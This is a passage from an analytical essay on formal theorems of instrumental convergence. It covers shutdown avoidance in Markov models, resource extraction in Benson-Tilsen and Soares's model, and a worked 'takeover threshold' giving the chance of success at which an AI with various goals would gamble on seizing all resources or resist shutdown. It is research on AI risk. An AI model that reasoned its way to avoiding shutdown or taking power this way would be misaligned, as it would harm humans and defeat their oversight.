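The modeler also has to decide whether to keep the count after shutdown. This doesn't affect the goal, since nothing after shutdown earns a reward. There is one OFF state if the count is dropped, but there are ten if it is kept, one for each total from one to nine good days and one for ten or more.

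These choices change what "most goals" means, because the theorems count permutations of rewards among states. The table below uses the average-reward version of the theory to compare shutting down at some point with staying on forever. The top row permutes an uncapped goal that gives a reward of 1 for each day on, because two states can't represent the lifetime cap. The other rows permute the goal with the lifetime cap.

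| What the state records | States | Goals that favor shutting down | Goals that favor staying on | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A count while the AI is on | 12 | 10 | 10 | 46 |
| A count that survives shutdown | 21 | 184,755 | 10 | 167,951 |

In the bottom row, the AI can remain permanently in ON₁₀ or in any of the ten OFF states. Staying on is strictly better only if ON₁₀ has a reward of 1 and every OFF state has a reward of 0, which happens in ten arrangements. Keeping a record after shutdown turns an even split into a very large majority for shutdown, without changing anything the capped agent cares about.

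The goal with a lifetime cap is one of the ties. Its rewards all fall on states that the AI passes through once, and a finite number of days doesn't affect an average over an endless future. An agent that maximized average reward would therefore be indifferent between one good day and ten. The average-reward theorems cover this goal, but they don't count it on either side.

A fair comparison with an uncapped sum of good days must use the same states for both goals, so the uncapped goal needs a counter that doesn't affect the values it assigns. Across all 21 states, the uncapped goal assigns 1 to every ON state and 0 to every OFF state. Of the 352,716 goals in its orbit, 167,960 favor shutting down at some point and only one, the uncapped sum itself, favors staying on forever.

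*MDPs are not subjective*, a blog post about the theory, rejects the objection that anyone could change the result by treating one state as a million, on the ground that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model. That is a good answer for a particular machine. If the machine's memory stores the number of good days and its reward depends on that number, the counter belongs in the state. But the theorems fix the states and then vary the goal, whereas a lifetime cap forces the modeler to choose states with one goal in mind. The resulting orbit includes goals that reward having shut down after exactly three good days, which few designers would choose.

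### Sums over regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a different kind of sum to study when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. Its model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with finitely many possible states. At every step, the agent allocates resources from its pool among the regions, and each region's allocation determines which actions the agent can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back.

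The agent's next pool consists of the resources it held back plus whatever the regions returned. Resources can include technology as well as energy and matter. For example, the agent might need to acquire the means to travel to a distant region before it can act there. Regions affect one another only through this pool, an assumption that Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is not entirely realistic.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

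$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

The paper's model has no sum over time, because "the value of a history is the value of its final state". Tarsney nevertheless lists the paper among those that assume a discounted sum of rewards, and Thorstad restates the model with an undiscounted sum over time steps.

If every region held one person and $U_i$ were that person's welfare, the formula would be a welfare sum. But the model doesn't require this. Each $U_i$ could be a number of paperclips, or the square root of a person's welfare, which would give priority to people who are badly off. The regions can also have unequal weights, whereas a welfare sum counts a unit of welfare equally wherever it occurs.

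### When the agent takes resources

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent's utility doesn't depend on the state of a particular region. If a cheap lunch in that region is compatible with some optimal strategy for the other regions, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A strategy that doesn't take them might be equally good.

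Theorem 2 adds a condition that removes the second possibility. Let $u$ be the most utility that the agent can get elsewhere without resources from the region. If those resources would allow it to get more than $u$ elsewhere, then *every* optimal strategy takes something from the region. This is because the region contributes the same utility whatever happens to it, so a strategy that takes nothing does worse than one that uses the region's resources to get more than $u$ elsewhere.

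Suppose an AI is indifferent to the region where humans live, and it can get 100 units of utility elsewhere without that region's energy and 130 with it. Theorem 2 then implies that the AI will take resources from that region.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited degree. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the best and worst states of the region by the agent's standards. If the resources would bring more than $u + \Delta$ elsewhere, every optimal strategy still takes some. In the example, an AI with a $\Delta$ of 20 takes resources, because 130 is more than 120. With a $\Delta$ of 40, the theorem no longer applies, and if taking resources would change the region from its best state to its worst, the AI does better by leaving them.

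The original model counts only the outcome at the end, so Thorstad's sum over time steps would change this threshold. The agent could lose up to $\Delta$ at every step, so over 100 steps a $\Delta$ of 20 could mean a loss of 2,000. Gains elsewhere would also accumulate, so the comparison would depend on when the losses and gains occurred.

### Capped goals in the resource model

A capped goal can fail the condition of Theorem 2. If the cap is 100 and the AI can reach 100 without the humans' energy, the extra energy can't raise its utility. Theorem 1 still applies, so taking the energy may be optimal, but leaving it is optimal too. If the cap is 120, the AI can't reach it without the energy, and Theorem 2 applies as before. The model has no chance events, so the AI doesn't have the doubt that kept Bostrom's paperclip maker checking its work.

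A capped total isn't a sum over regions. Suppose each of two regions can contain 0 or 1 unit of welfare, and the total is capped at 1. Adding a unit to the first region raises the value from 0 to 1 if the second is empty, but adds nothing if the second is full. In a sum over regions, the unit would add the same amount in both cases. Separate caps for each region would fit the formula.

Theorems 1 and 2 don't depend on this formula, though. Their proofs assume only that the agent is indifferent to the state of one region, so they would still work if the agent combined the values of the other regions in some other way.

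The cap also affects the argument that Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw from the model. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that having more energy elsewhere isn't enough. Sunlight brings each square meter of land around ten million joules a day, and an agent has reason to take that as well unless doing so uses more resources than it provides. This is a good reply if more resources always help. But if an agent can reach its cap using only the asteroid belt, abundance elsewhere does remove its reason to take anything from Earth.

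### A welfare sum is not indifferent to humans

Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply to a welfare maximizer in the region where humans live, because the welfare there affects its utility. A paperclip maximizer isn't indifferent to that region either, even though it is indifferent to the humans, because it would value paperclips there as much as anywhere else.

Theorem 3 can apply to a welfare sum, but its condition may be hard to meet. If the region could support either Barrington's hundred humans, with a total welfare of 100, or super-beneficiaries with a total of 10 million, then $\Delta$ is at least 9,999,900. Unless using the region's resources elsewhere would bring a gain larger than $\Delta$, the theorem doesn't imply that the AI takes any of them.

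The humans still wouldn't be safe, because the AI would have reason to replace them with super-beneficiaries who stayed in the same region. If the replacement produced no resources for use elsewhere, the model would classify it as a "null action", as it would leaving the region alone. The theorems are about whether the agent extracts resources, and they don't cover everything it might do to the people who live there.

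Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe example does include changes of this kind. Each region is a row of bits, which are 0 or 1 until the agent burns them. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region.

Suppose the humans' region is 0101 and the humans like it that way. An agent that cares only about this region burns one of the 0s and uses the energy to turn the other into a 1. The region now has three 1s instead of two, but the pattern is gone. An agent indifferent to the region burns all of the region's bits, or all but one, if enough 0s elsewhere need flipping. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its values are, the agent doesn't leave the region alone.

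That conclusion holds for the goals in their example, which always favor another 1. If the agent's goal counted at most two 1s in the humans' region and gave no weight to other regions, leaving 0101 untouched would be optimal, but so would burning both 0s. The agent would have no reason to prefer interfering or leaving the region alone.

### Thorstad's objections to the resource model

In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad argues that these theorems describe trade-offs between regions, which moral philosophers have discussed for decades, and don't address whether AI threatens humanity's existence. An argument for that threat, he says, needs to show that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He adds that, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for them, an agent with no concern for humans would unsurprisingly treat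 them badly.

This criticism is fair when the theorems are used to support a claim about agents in general. It is weaker when the goal is a sum of welfare, because critics of the welfare maximizer object to exactly these familiar trade-offs. Thorstad's own examples are the Repugnant Conclusion and utility monsters, imaginary beings who gain so much from resources that maximizing total welfare would mean giving them everything. But the model adds little to the critics' case, since Barrington's example requires only arithmetic.

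He also objects that the model leaves out the designers, who have to choose the weight of the humans' region and could easily make it large. The agent would then move resources into that region, which he says isn't obviously bad. But with that weighting, the AI's goal would no longer be a welfare sum, which weights every region equally. A large weight also might not help the humans. If the agent values total welfare in their region, it has even more reason to fill that region with super-beneficiaries.

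Thorstad also thinks it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as those in the Bit Universe, and he notes that the agent in the model has no grasp of why a harmful trade-off might be wrong. These objections don't apply in the same way to an AI whose goal is known to be a welfare sum, because simple preferences are part of its description. Someone who accepts total utilitarianism might also deny that the trade-offs are wrong. Thorstad replies that on some definitions the result would then not count as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lost all its power.

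Finally, he suggests that designers could prevent the worst trade-offs with simple changes, such as a bounded utility function. A bound helps if the agent also values leaving humans alone. If an intact human region is worth 2 and everything elsewhere is worth at most 1, no gain elsewhere can compensate for destroying the region. But an agent with the earlier goal of $1-(1/2)^n$ always wants another paperclip, even though its utility is bounded, so if it is indifferent to humans, it would still take their resources under Theorem 2.

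He also proposes estimating the probability $p$ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiplying the act's utility by $p$ or $p^2$. The choice matters in Barrington's example. Suppose $p$ is 0.01% for replacing the hundred humans and 100% for leaving them alone. Multiplying by $p$ gives replacement a value of 1,000, which is still more than 100. Multiplying by $p^2$ gives it 0.1, so leaving the humans alone scores higher. But a replacement population with more than ten billion units of welfare would again exceed 100. Thorstad's remaining suggestion, to ignore any act for which $p$ falls below a threshold, avoids this problem because no amount of welfare can make up for a probability below the threshold.

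### Results that don't add over time or space

Other theorems use neither kind of sum. In Turner and Tadepalli's framework, an outcome can be a state, a whole history or the receipt of an object. One of their analyses of Montezuma's Revenge rewards only what is on the screen at step 1,000. Their definition of retargetability does not restrict how a parameter combines the parts of an outcome. Tarsney's decision trees likewise allow any assignment of utilities to final outcomes.

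Both approaches can express the lifetime cap without a counter. The outcome is the whole history, and its value is the number of good days or 10, whichever is smaller. Both can just as easily express the lifetime welfare of whoever is worse off overall. Tarsney's agents maximize expected utility, but that is a sum over possible outcomes, and an agent with any of these goals can maximize it.

Some results about options and power use no sums over time or regions, so those sums can't be what makes power useful. They also don't support the claim that the theorems assume a welfare sum, because every model that contains them also allows goals that ignore welfare. They offer some support for the narrower claim that the models cover uncapped sums more easily than capped goals. A lifetime cap needs extra states before it fits the Markov model, and Theorem 2 excludes an agent that can reach its cap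 without taking anything from the region. But these limits apply equally to capped goals about paperclips and about welfare, and an uncapped paperclip count fits both models as easily as a welfare sum does.

The sums are also no evidence that welfare maximizers would go further than other agents to gain power. Theorem 2 requires only that extra resources bring some improvement, and an AI meets that condition whether it could use them to create ten million units of welfare or to make one more paperclip.

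## Returns to resources and how much power is worth taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorem 2 covers resources that an agent can take without setting back its goal, so it concerns only whether the agent would choose to take them. But an attempt to take power from people who resist could fail and leave the agent with less than it had. Two agents that would both like more power may therefore differ greatly in how much they would risk to get it.

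### From useful to worth pursuing

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that the agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

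Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people seek control over humanity than seek a salary, and he thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power.

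An AI whose only goal is a welfare sum lacks most of Thorstad's reasons for restraint. Fairness and law matter to it only through their effects on welfare, and its victims' welfare is only one part of the total. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a severe kind of misalignment, in which an agent values something so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. Barrington's example fits, because replacing the hundred humans loses 100 units of welfare and gains 10 million. Capping total welfare at 100 would prevent the swamping, since the replacement would then add nothing. A cap wouldn't prevent it for an AI that counts only paperclips, because that goal gives no weight to human disempowerment and so any gain in paperclips would outweigh it.

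Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad replies that an AI might value keeping its options open, as people do, without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Biases under random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Some people have suggested to him that a superintelligence would face lower costs. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the agent's desires. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible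 would lose time by gathering resources first, however intelligent it was.

He then asks what a superintelligent agent would choose if its desires were random. In his model, the value the agent places on each possible world is drawn independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same mean. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, because the difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent deviations from that mean and so is symmetric around zero.

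This 50% applies to the choice between disempowering humanity and leaving it alone, if each is a single act. As Tarsney points out, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But when more acts are available, no single act need be likely. Gallow proves only that each of $n$ acts has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

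He does find three biases. The first favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have one guaranteed outcome, while a third leads to one of two other outcomes with equal odds. If the values of all four outcomes come from the same normal distribution, each guaranteed act is best about 35% of the time and the uncertain one about 30%. The uncertain act's value is an average of two random values, which is less likely to be extreme, so it is less often the highest of the three. If a takeover's result depends on how humans respond, it may leave more to chance than the alternatives, and this bias would then count slightly against it.

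Another bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to one prize. If it also cares whether its desires change, it has three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping its desires. If the values of these outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

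The remaining bias, which favours choices that allow more choices later, sounds closest to power-seeking. Gallow shows that it can even favour risking death. Suppose a game has up to ten rounds. In each round, an agent either takes a safe option, which ends the game, or plays Russian roulette and continues if it survives. The agent has eleven possible plans, and only one takes the safe option in the first round. If the agent is equally likely to adopt any plan and sticks to it, the probability that it starts with roulette is 10/11.

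These biases are not guarantees, and Gallow warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence.

His assumption that the value of one world gives no information about another makes sense under complete ignorance of the AI's goal, but it fits poorly once the goal concerns an amount of something. If an AI wants paperclips or welfare, and more resources produce more of either, then controlling everything is at least as good for its goal as controlling half, which is at least as good as controlling nothing. The risk worth taking depends on how much better each step is.

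### Buying power with risk

Tarsney's decision trees include the choice that matters here. An agent can accept a weaker position, or run a risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a stronger one. When the stronger position offers every small adjustment to the lotteries in the weaker one, any expected-utility maximizer that prefers some outcomes to others will run the risk if it is small enough. When the stronger position only adds some lotteries, the agent may run a risk for it or may not. Tarsney doesn't put a number on "small enough", but the calculation is short. If the bad outcome is worse than both positions, the agent accepts any risk below

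$$\frac{u(\text{stronger}) - u(\text{weaker})}{u(\text{stronger}) - u(\text{bad})}$$

The earlier factory had a 1% chance of making too few paperclips, a 98% chance of making exactly 32 and a 1% chance of making 40, and more power could halve the risk of too few. Suppose "too few" means none, and that this is also the bad outcome the agent risks in seeking power. If its goal is capped at 32, the agent accepts a risk of up to about 0.5% to get that power. If the count is uncapped, the power raises the expected number of paperclips from 31.76 to 31.96, and the agent accepts almost the same risk, up to about 0.6%.

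The capped and uncapped agents accept different risks when the stronger position offers more power. Suppose it lets the agent guarantee any of the three outcomes, which Tarsney calls absolute power. The capped agent accepts a risk of up to 1%, because its chance of falling short is already only 1%. The uncapped agent would expect 40 paperclips instead of 31.76, so it accepts a risk of up to about 21%.

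Absolute power also avoids the gaps in Tarsney's ranking, because it includes the veto, the boost and every other kind of power. He adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-total control. It may predict little about an AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for total control, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

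Power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power can come at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer. A takeover is an extreme example, because the AI gets the resources only if humans lose them. Tarsney leaves for later work how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. If the agent's goal is known, this can be worked out with a simple model.

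### The takeover threshold

Suppose that an AI can keep a share $s$ of all resources for certain, or gamble on taking everything. The gamble succeeds with probability $p$, and if it fails the AI gets nothing. Let $v(x)$ be how good a share $x$ is by the standard of the AI's goal, with $v(0) = 0$. An AI that maximizes expected value gambles when

$$p \cdot v(1) > v(s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{v(s)}{v(1)}$$

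The threshold is $s$ with linear returns, where $v(x) = x$, and $\sqrt{s}$ with square-root returns. If value rises linearly until the AI has a share $c$ and then stays flat, the threshold is $s/c$ when $s$ is below $c$. When $s$ is at least $c$, the AI has nothing to gain and never strictly prefers the gamble.

| Value of resources | Quiet share of 1% | Quiet share of 10% | Quiet share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
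| Linear | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Square root | 10% | 32% | 71% |
| Capped at half of everything | 2% | 20% | never |
| Capped at a tenth of everything | 10% | never | never |
| Capped at a hundredth of everything | never | never | never |

The level of the cap matters as much as whether there is one. With a quiet share of 1%, an AI whose goal takes half of all resources to satisfy will gamble once the chance of success reaches 2%, almost as readily as an AI with linear returns. If the goal takes only a tenth of all resources, the threshold is 10%, the same as for an AI with uncapped square-root returns.

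With near-absolute power, $p$ is close to 100%, and every goal in the table favours the gamble unless the quiet share already meets the goal's cap. Apart from that exception, the shape of the goal matters little. It matters most for an AI with a modest chance of success. At $p = 5\%$ and a quiet share of 1%, the linear goal favours a takeover but the square-root goal does not.

The model sets the value of failure at zero, which may be wrong in either direction. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares all three outcomes: what the AI expects from cooperation, from successful aggression and from failed aggression. When failure is worse than success, the threshold becomes

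$$p > \frac{v(\text{quiet}) - v(\text{failure})}{v(\text{success}) - v(\text{failure})}$$

If an AI expects humans to delete it whatever it does, the quiet option may be no better than failure. If so, the numerator is zero, and any chance of success is enough to make trying to take power worthwhile. This applies to a capped goal too, unless the goal will be fully met without the AI.

Failure can also be worse than having nothing. If returns are linear and the quiet option is worth 1, success 100 and failure −100, perhaps because the attempt starts a war, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt rises from 1% to about 50%. A welfare maximizer therefore has a reason for caution that a paperclip maximizer lacks, because it counts the suffering that a failed takeover causes, while a paperclip maximizer counts only the lost paperclips.

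The value of success may outweigh that reason. In Barrington's example, suppose the quiet option yields the hundred happy humans, worth 100, success yields the super-beneficiaries, worth 10 million, and failure kills everyone, worth 0. The AI gambles if its chance of success exceeds 0.001%. If failure instead left misery worth −100,000, a thousand times as much as the humans' happiness, the threshold would still be only about 1%.

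### Why a sum of welfare need not be linear

Those figures assume that a hundred thousand times as much welfare is available and that it is worth a hundred thousand times as much to the AI. Neither assumption follows from the AI having a goal that sums welfare. Linear returns to resources require that more resources keep producing welfare at the same rate, and that more welfare keeps adding value at the same rate.

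Suppose $N$ people share an amount $R$ of resources equally, and each person's welfare is the square root of their share. The total is

$$N\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}} = \sqrt{NR}$$

Summed welfare can have diminishing returns to resources if the population is fixed, but it rises linearly if the population grows in proportion to resources. Suppose a hundred people with 100 units of resources have a total welfare of 100, and the same people with 400 units have a total of 200. If the population also grows to 400, the total is 400.

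The formula oddly implies that total welfare rises without limit as more people share the same resources. Subtracting a small constant from each person's welfare removes this implication. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of their share, minus 1, so that a person with one unit has zero welfare. With 100 units, one person has a welfare of 9, ten people have a total of about 21.6, twenty-five people have 25, and a hundred people have zero. The best population is twenty-five, each with 4 units of resources and a welfare of 1. With 200 units, the best population is fifty, and the total is 50. As its resources grow, a welfare maximizer that can create people therefore keeps adding people with 4 units each, and every additional 100 units raises total welfare by 25.

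Linearity therefore comes from the freedom to create new individuals. It also requires that duplicate minds add their full value and that the universe's finite size doesn't stop expansion at a relevant scale.

An AI that counted only existing people would be in a different position, partly because resources that people control already serve its goal. Suppose a hundred people have 100 units of resources under human rule, half of them with 1.5 units each and half with 0.5. If welfare is again the square root of a person's share, the total is about 96.6. An AI that took control and divided everything equally could raise it to 100. If a failed takeover would leave everyone with nothing, the AI would attempt one only if its chance of success exceeded about 96.6%. Resources that people control don't serve a goal of making paperclips, except where people use them to make paperclips.

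The other step, from welfare to value, concerns the AI's attitude to risk. An AI that maximizes the expected square root of total welfare still ranks certain outcomes as a welfare sum does, and differs only in its choices between gambles. Total utilitarians usually maximize expected total welfare, which is linear, but the ranking alone doesn't require this. With a quiet share of 1% and nothing on failure, the two steps combine as follows:

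| Population | What the AI maximizes | Gambles when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with resources | expected total welfare | 1% |
| Fixed | expected total welfare | 10% |
| Grows with resources | expected square root of total welfare | 10% |
| Fixed | expected square root of total welfare | 32% |

All four are uncapped welfare goals, and the AI can always advance them further with more resources. A paperclip count doesn't include welfare, but it belongs with the top row if each additional ton of steel yields as many paperclips as the last. The critics of the welfare maximizer are right about a welfare sum with linear returns, but the linear returns are what make the threshold low.

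### Paying an AI not to gamble

Shulman suggested that if people can't make AI systems robustly safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what such a system gains from cooperating and what it would gain from successful aggression. By the threshold formula, both measures could work because each brings $v(\text{quiet})$ closer to $v(\text{success})$.

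Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, test a recent version of this idea, which they attribute to Thornley and MacAskill. The proposal is to make AI systems strongly risk-averse over resources, so that even misaligned ones would accept a modest payment to cooperate. The recommended form of risk aversion has the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

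where $x$ is the agent's wealth and $\alpha$ sets how averse it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's existing wealth makes no difference to which gambles it accepts. Extra wealth multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor. Dhoot and colleagues list this as an advantage for training, since a developer can tell which choice to reward without knowing what else the agent has. Square-root returns and caps don't have this property.

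With risk aversion set to the paper's value of 0.01 per dollar, the agent values a coin flip for \$100 at about \$38, so it takes the gamble over a sure \$37 but not over a sure \$39. It still accepts risk when the gamble is good enough. For example, it prefers a 75% chance of \$600 to a sure \$5.

The same function gives the payment needed to persuade an agent not to attempt a takeover. Suppose the attempt would bring \$1 trillion with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. An agent with linear returns would need at least $p$ times \$1 trillion. The risk-averse agent would accept any payment above $-\ln(1-p)/\alpha$, because it values \$1 trillion hardly more than a few thousand dollars.

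| Chance of success | Payment needed, linear returns | Payment needed, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | \$10 billion | \$1 |
| 50% | \$500 billion | \$69 |
| 99% | \$990 billion | \$461 |
| 99.9% | \$999 billion | \$691 |

This agent's goal is bounded but not capped, because the agent always prefers more money. The paperclip goal $1-(1/2)^n$ has the same shape, with $\alpha$ about 0.69 per paperclip. Under Theorem 2, an agent with that goal would take free resources, just as an agent that counts paperclips without a cap would. But if it could keep ten paperclips for certain, it would gamble them on an unlimited supply only if its chance of success exceeded about 99.9%. The two agents therefore both seek more resources but differ greatly in how much they would risk to get them.

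Dhoot and colleagues tested whether training can produce such preferences. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two sizes each of the Qwen and Gemma language models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. They then offered the models hypothetical choices. In one, a model with \$70,000 chose between an 86% chance of gaining \$28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining \$890,000, and would lose everything if the gamble it chose failed. The second gamble has a much higher expected gain, about \$679,000 against \$14,000, but the risk-averse choice is the first because it has the lower chance of ruin.

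The training worked unevenly. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose the risk-averse option 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained directly on the original format chose it between 46% and 57% of the time. For the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on questions close to the point of indifference. The Gemma models' risk aversion carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but less strongly to choices about saving lives.

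Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a system would do with a real chance of taking control. Caution about money also carries over only weakly to choices about lives, which may matter for a welfare maximizer. An AI could be cautious with its own budget and still value a guaranteed amount of welfare the same as a 1% chance of a hundred times that amount. It would then value a payment only for the welfare it could buy, and its price would again be the one in the linear column.

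### When the quiet option can fail

The table of thresholds lists "never" for an AI whose quiet share guarantees its cap. Suppose instead that the quiet option meets the cap only 99% of the time and otherwise brings nothing, while a successful takeover always meets it. The AI then gambles on a takeover when $p$ exceeds 99%. In general, if the quiet option succeeds with probability $q$, the threshold for the capped goal is $q$. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which still has some doubt about whether it has 32 paperclips, would make the same comparison if a takeover offered a better way to check.

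This AI gains at most one percentage point of certainty, which is tiny by its own standard. Humans still lose as much as they would to an AI with unlimited ambitions, because the cap limits the AI's benefit but not the harm to others. If the AI's chance of success is 99.9%, even a small gain is enough to make taking power worthwhile.

Human distrust could lower $q$ a good deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) counts confrontation as rational when it has higher expected utility than the alternative, taking the risk of shutdown into account. It also argues that rational humans who expect an AI to turn against them will try to shut it down first. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50%, shutdown is worth nothing to the AI, and the quiet share is otherwise 1%. The threshold then falls from 1% to 0.5% for linear returns and from 10% to 5%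 for square-root returns. For a goal capped at or below that share, it falls from "never" to 50%.

The assumption that shutdown is worth nothing fits a capped paperclip goal better than a capped welfare goal. If the AI is off and nobody else makes paperclips, it gets none. But people still have welfare after an AI shuts down, and if they can keep it at the cap without help, the AI's goal is still fully met when they act first and shut it down. A cap therefore protects humans from this spiral of suspicion only when they would meet it without the AI.

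Caps are more robust in another way than the earlier discussion of ties suggests. An AI whose goal was capped welfare plus a trace of value for paperclips would refuse to shut down for one extra paperclip, as long as refusing carried no risk. A risky takeover is a different choice. Let the cap be worth 1 and all the resources in the world be worth another 0.001 in paperclips. If the AI's quiet share of 1% guarantees the cap and failure would leave it with nothing, it gambles only when its chance of success exceeds

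$$\frac{1.00001}{1.001} \approx 99.9\%$$

So a slightly imperfect cap may fail completely when power is free and still hold when power is dangerous to seek.

This model supports a simple case that linear welfare sums are worse than capped goals. If the quiet option gives a share $s$ with probability $q$, an AI with linear returns gambles when $p$ exceeds $qs$, while one whose returns are capped at or below $s$ gambles only when $p$ exceeds $q$. Since $s$ is less than 1, the linear AI gambles whenever the capped one would, and in many situations where the capped one would not. It also takes a far larger share to dissuade the linear AI from gambling. The same is true of an AI that values paperclips linearly, given the same shares and probabilities.

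A low threshold for attempting a takeover, however, leads to failed attempts. An AI that tries with a 2% chance of success fails 49 times out of 50, and the people who survive learn what kind of system they have built. A capped AI with a quiet option that is 99% reliable gives no such warning, because it attempts a takeover only when it is almost sure to win. This makes the capped AI harder to detect, but it doesn't make it more dangerous than the other AI at any given chance of success.

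The case against relying on caps grows stronger as AI systems become more capable, because greater ability raises $p$ and the quiet option must then be more reliable for the AI to choose it. If an AI has a 99.99% chance of taking control, a promise from a government or a company that holds 99.9% of the time is not reliable enough. Such an AI leaves humans in charge only if its goal will be met whatever they do, or if their offer is more likely to meet that goal than taking control is.

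## Length of horizon and the discount rate

The takeover threshold compares outcomes as if they all arrived at once. But gaining power takes time, and an agent usually gives up some of what it wants while it prepares. That sacrifice makes sense only if the agent values later results enough.

### Patience in the theorems

The results from Turner and colleagues that need exact symmetries in the environment hold at every discount rate. Their more widely applicable results, including the one about avoiding shutdown, hold only for average reward, or $\gamma = 1$.

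A little of this also holds for discount rates just below 1. POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the matching claim about optimal actions to future work. One difficulty is that how close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the goal, and no single rate below 1 is close enough for every goal. With the factory's original rewards, $\gamma$ has to be above 2/3 for carrying on to be better. If OFF brings 2.99 instead of 2, $\gamma$ has to be above about 0.997.

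At the other extreme, when $\gamma = 0$, the bias towards power can disappear. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with two rooms, where the right-hand room offers more options. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the two entrances are equally likely to have the higher reward. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state, so it ignores the extra options on the right and is equally likely to prefer either room. Turner and colleagues say that this remark is not a proof, but Turner proves in his thesis that, with rewards of this kind and no chance events, all actions are equally likely to be optimal at $\gamma = 0$.

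The factory shows how the bias grows with patience. Suppose again that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Carrying on is better than complying when

$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{DEPOT}) + \gamma \max\{R(\text{NORTH}), R(\text{SOUTH})\} > R(\text{OFF})$$

DEPOT's reward averages 1/2 and the better workshop's averages 2/3, so the left side averages $1/2 + \gamma/6$. Because OFF's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this average is also the probability that carrying on is better. At $\gamma = 0$ the probability is 50%, so an agent that ignores future rewards has no bias towards carrying on, though it still avoids shutdown half the time. The probability rises to about 58% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 65% at 0.9 and 67% at 1.

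Turner proves that the same policy is optimal at every discount rate between 0 and 1 if a goal gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all others, and there are no chance events. For example, a machine that values only being in NORTH takes the shortest route there however much it discounts future rewards, because no other state gives it a reward.

In the model by Krakovna and Kramar, the proportion of training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown also rises with patience, because more repeatable states count. These include states up to 21 steps further away than shutdown at $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 458 steps further away at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't settle on a precise version of the claim. It suggests limiting the goals to a finite set by bounding and rounding the rewards, which would give "proportion"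 a clear meaning.

None of this proves Turner and colleagues' conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that they offer it "without extended argument". Someone might defend it by saying that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. Thorstad replies, citing Gallow, that disempowering humans could also close off options, since the agent might then have fewer others to interact with.

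### POWER in gridworlds

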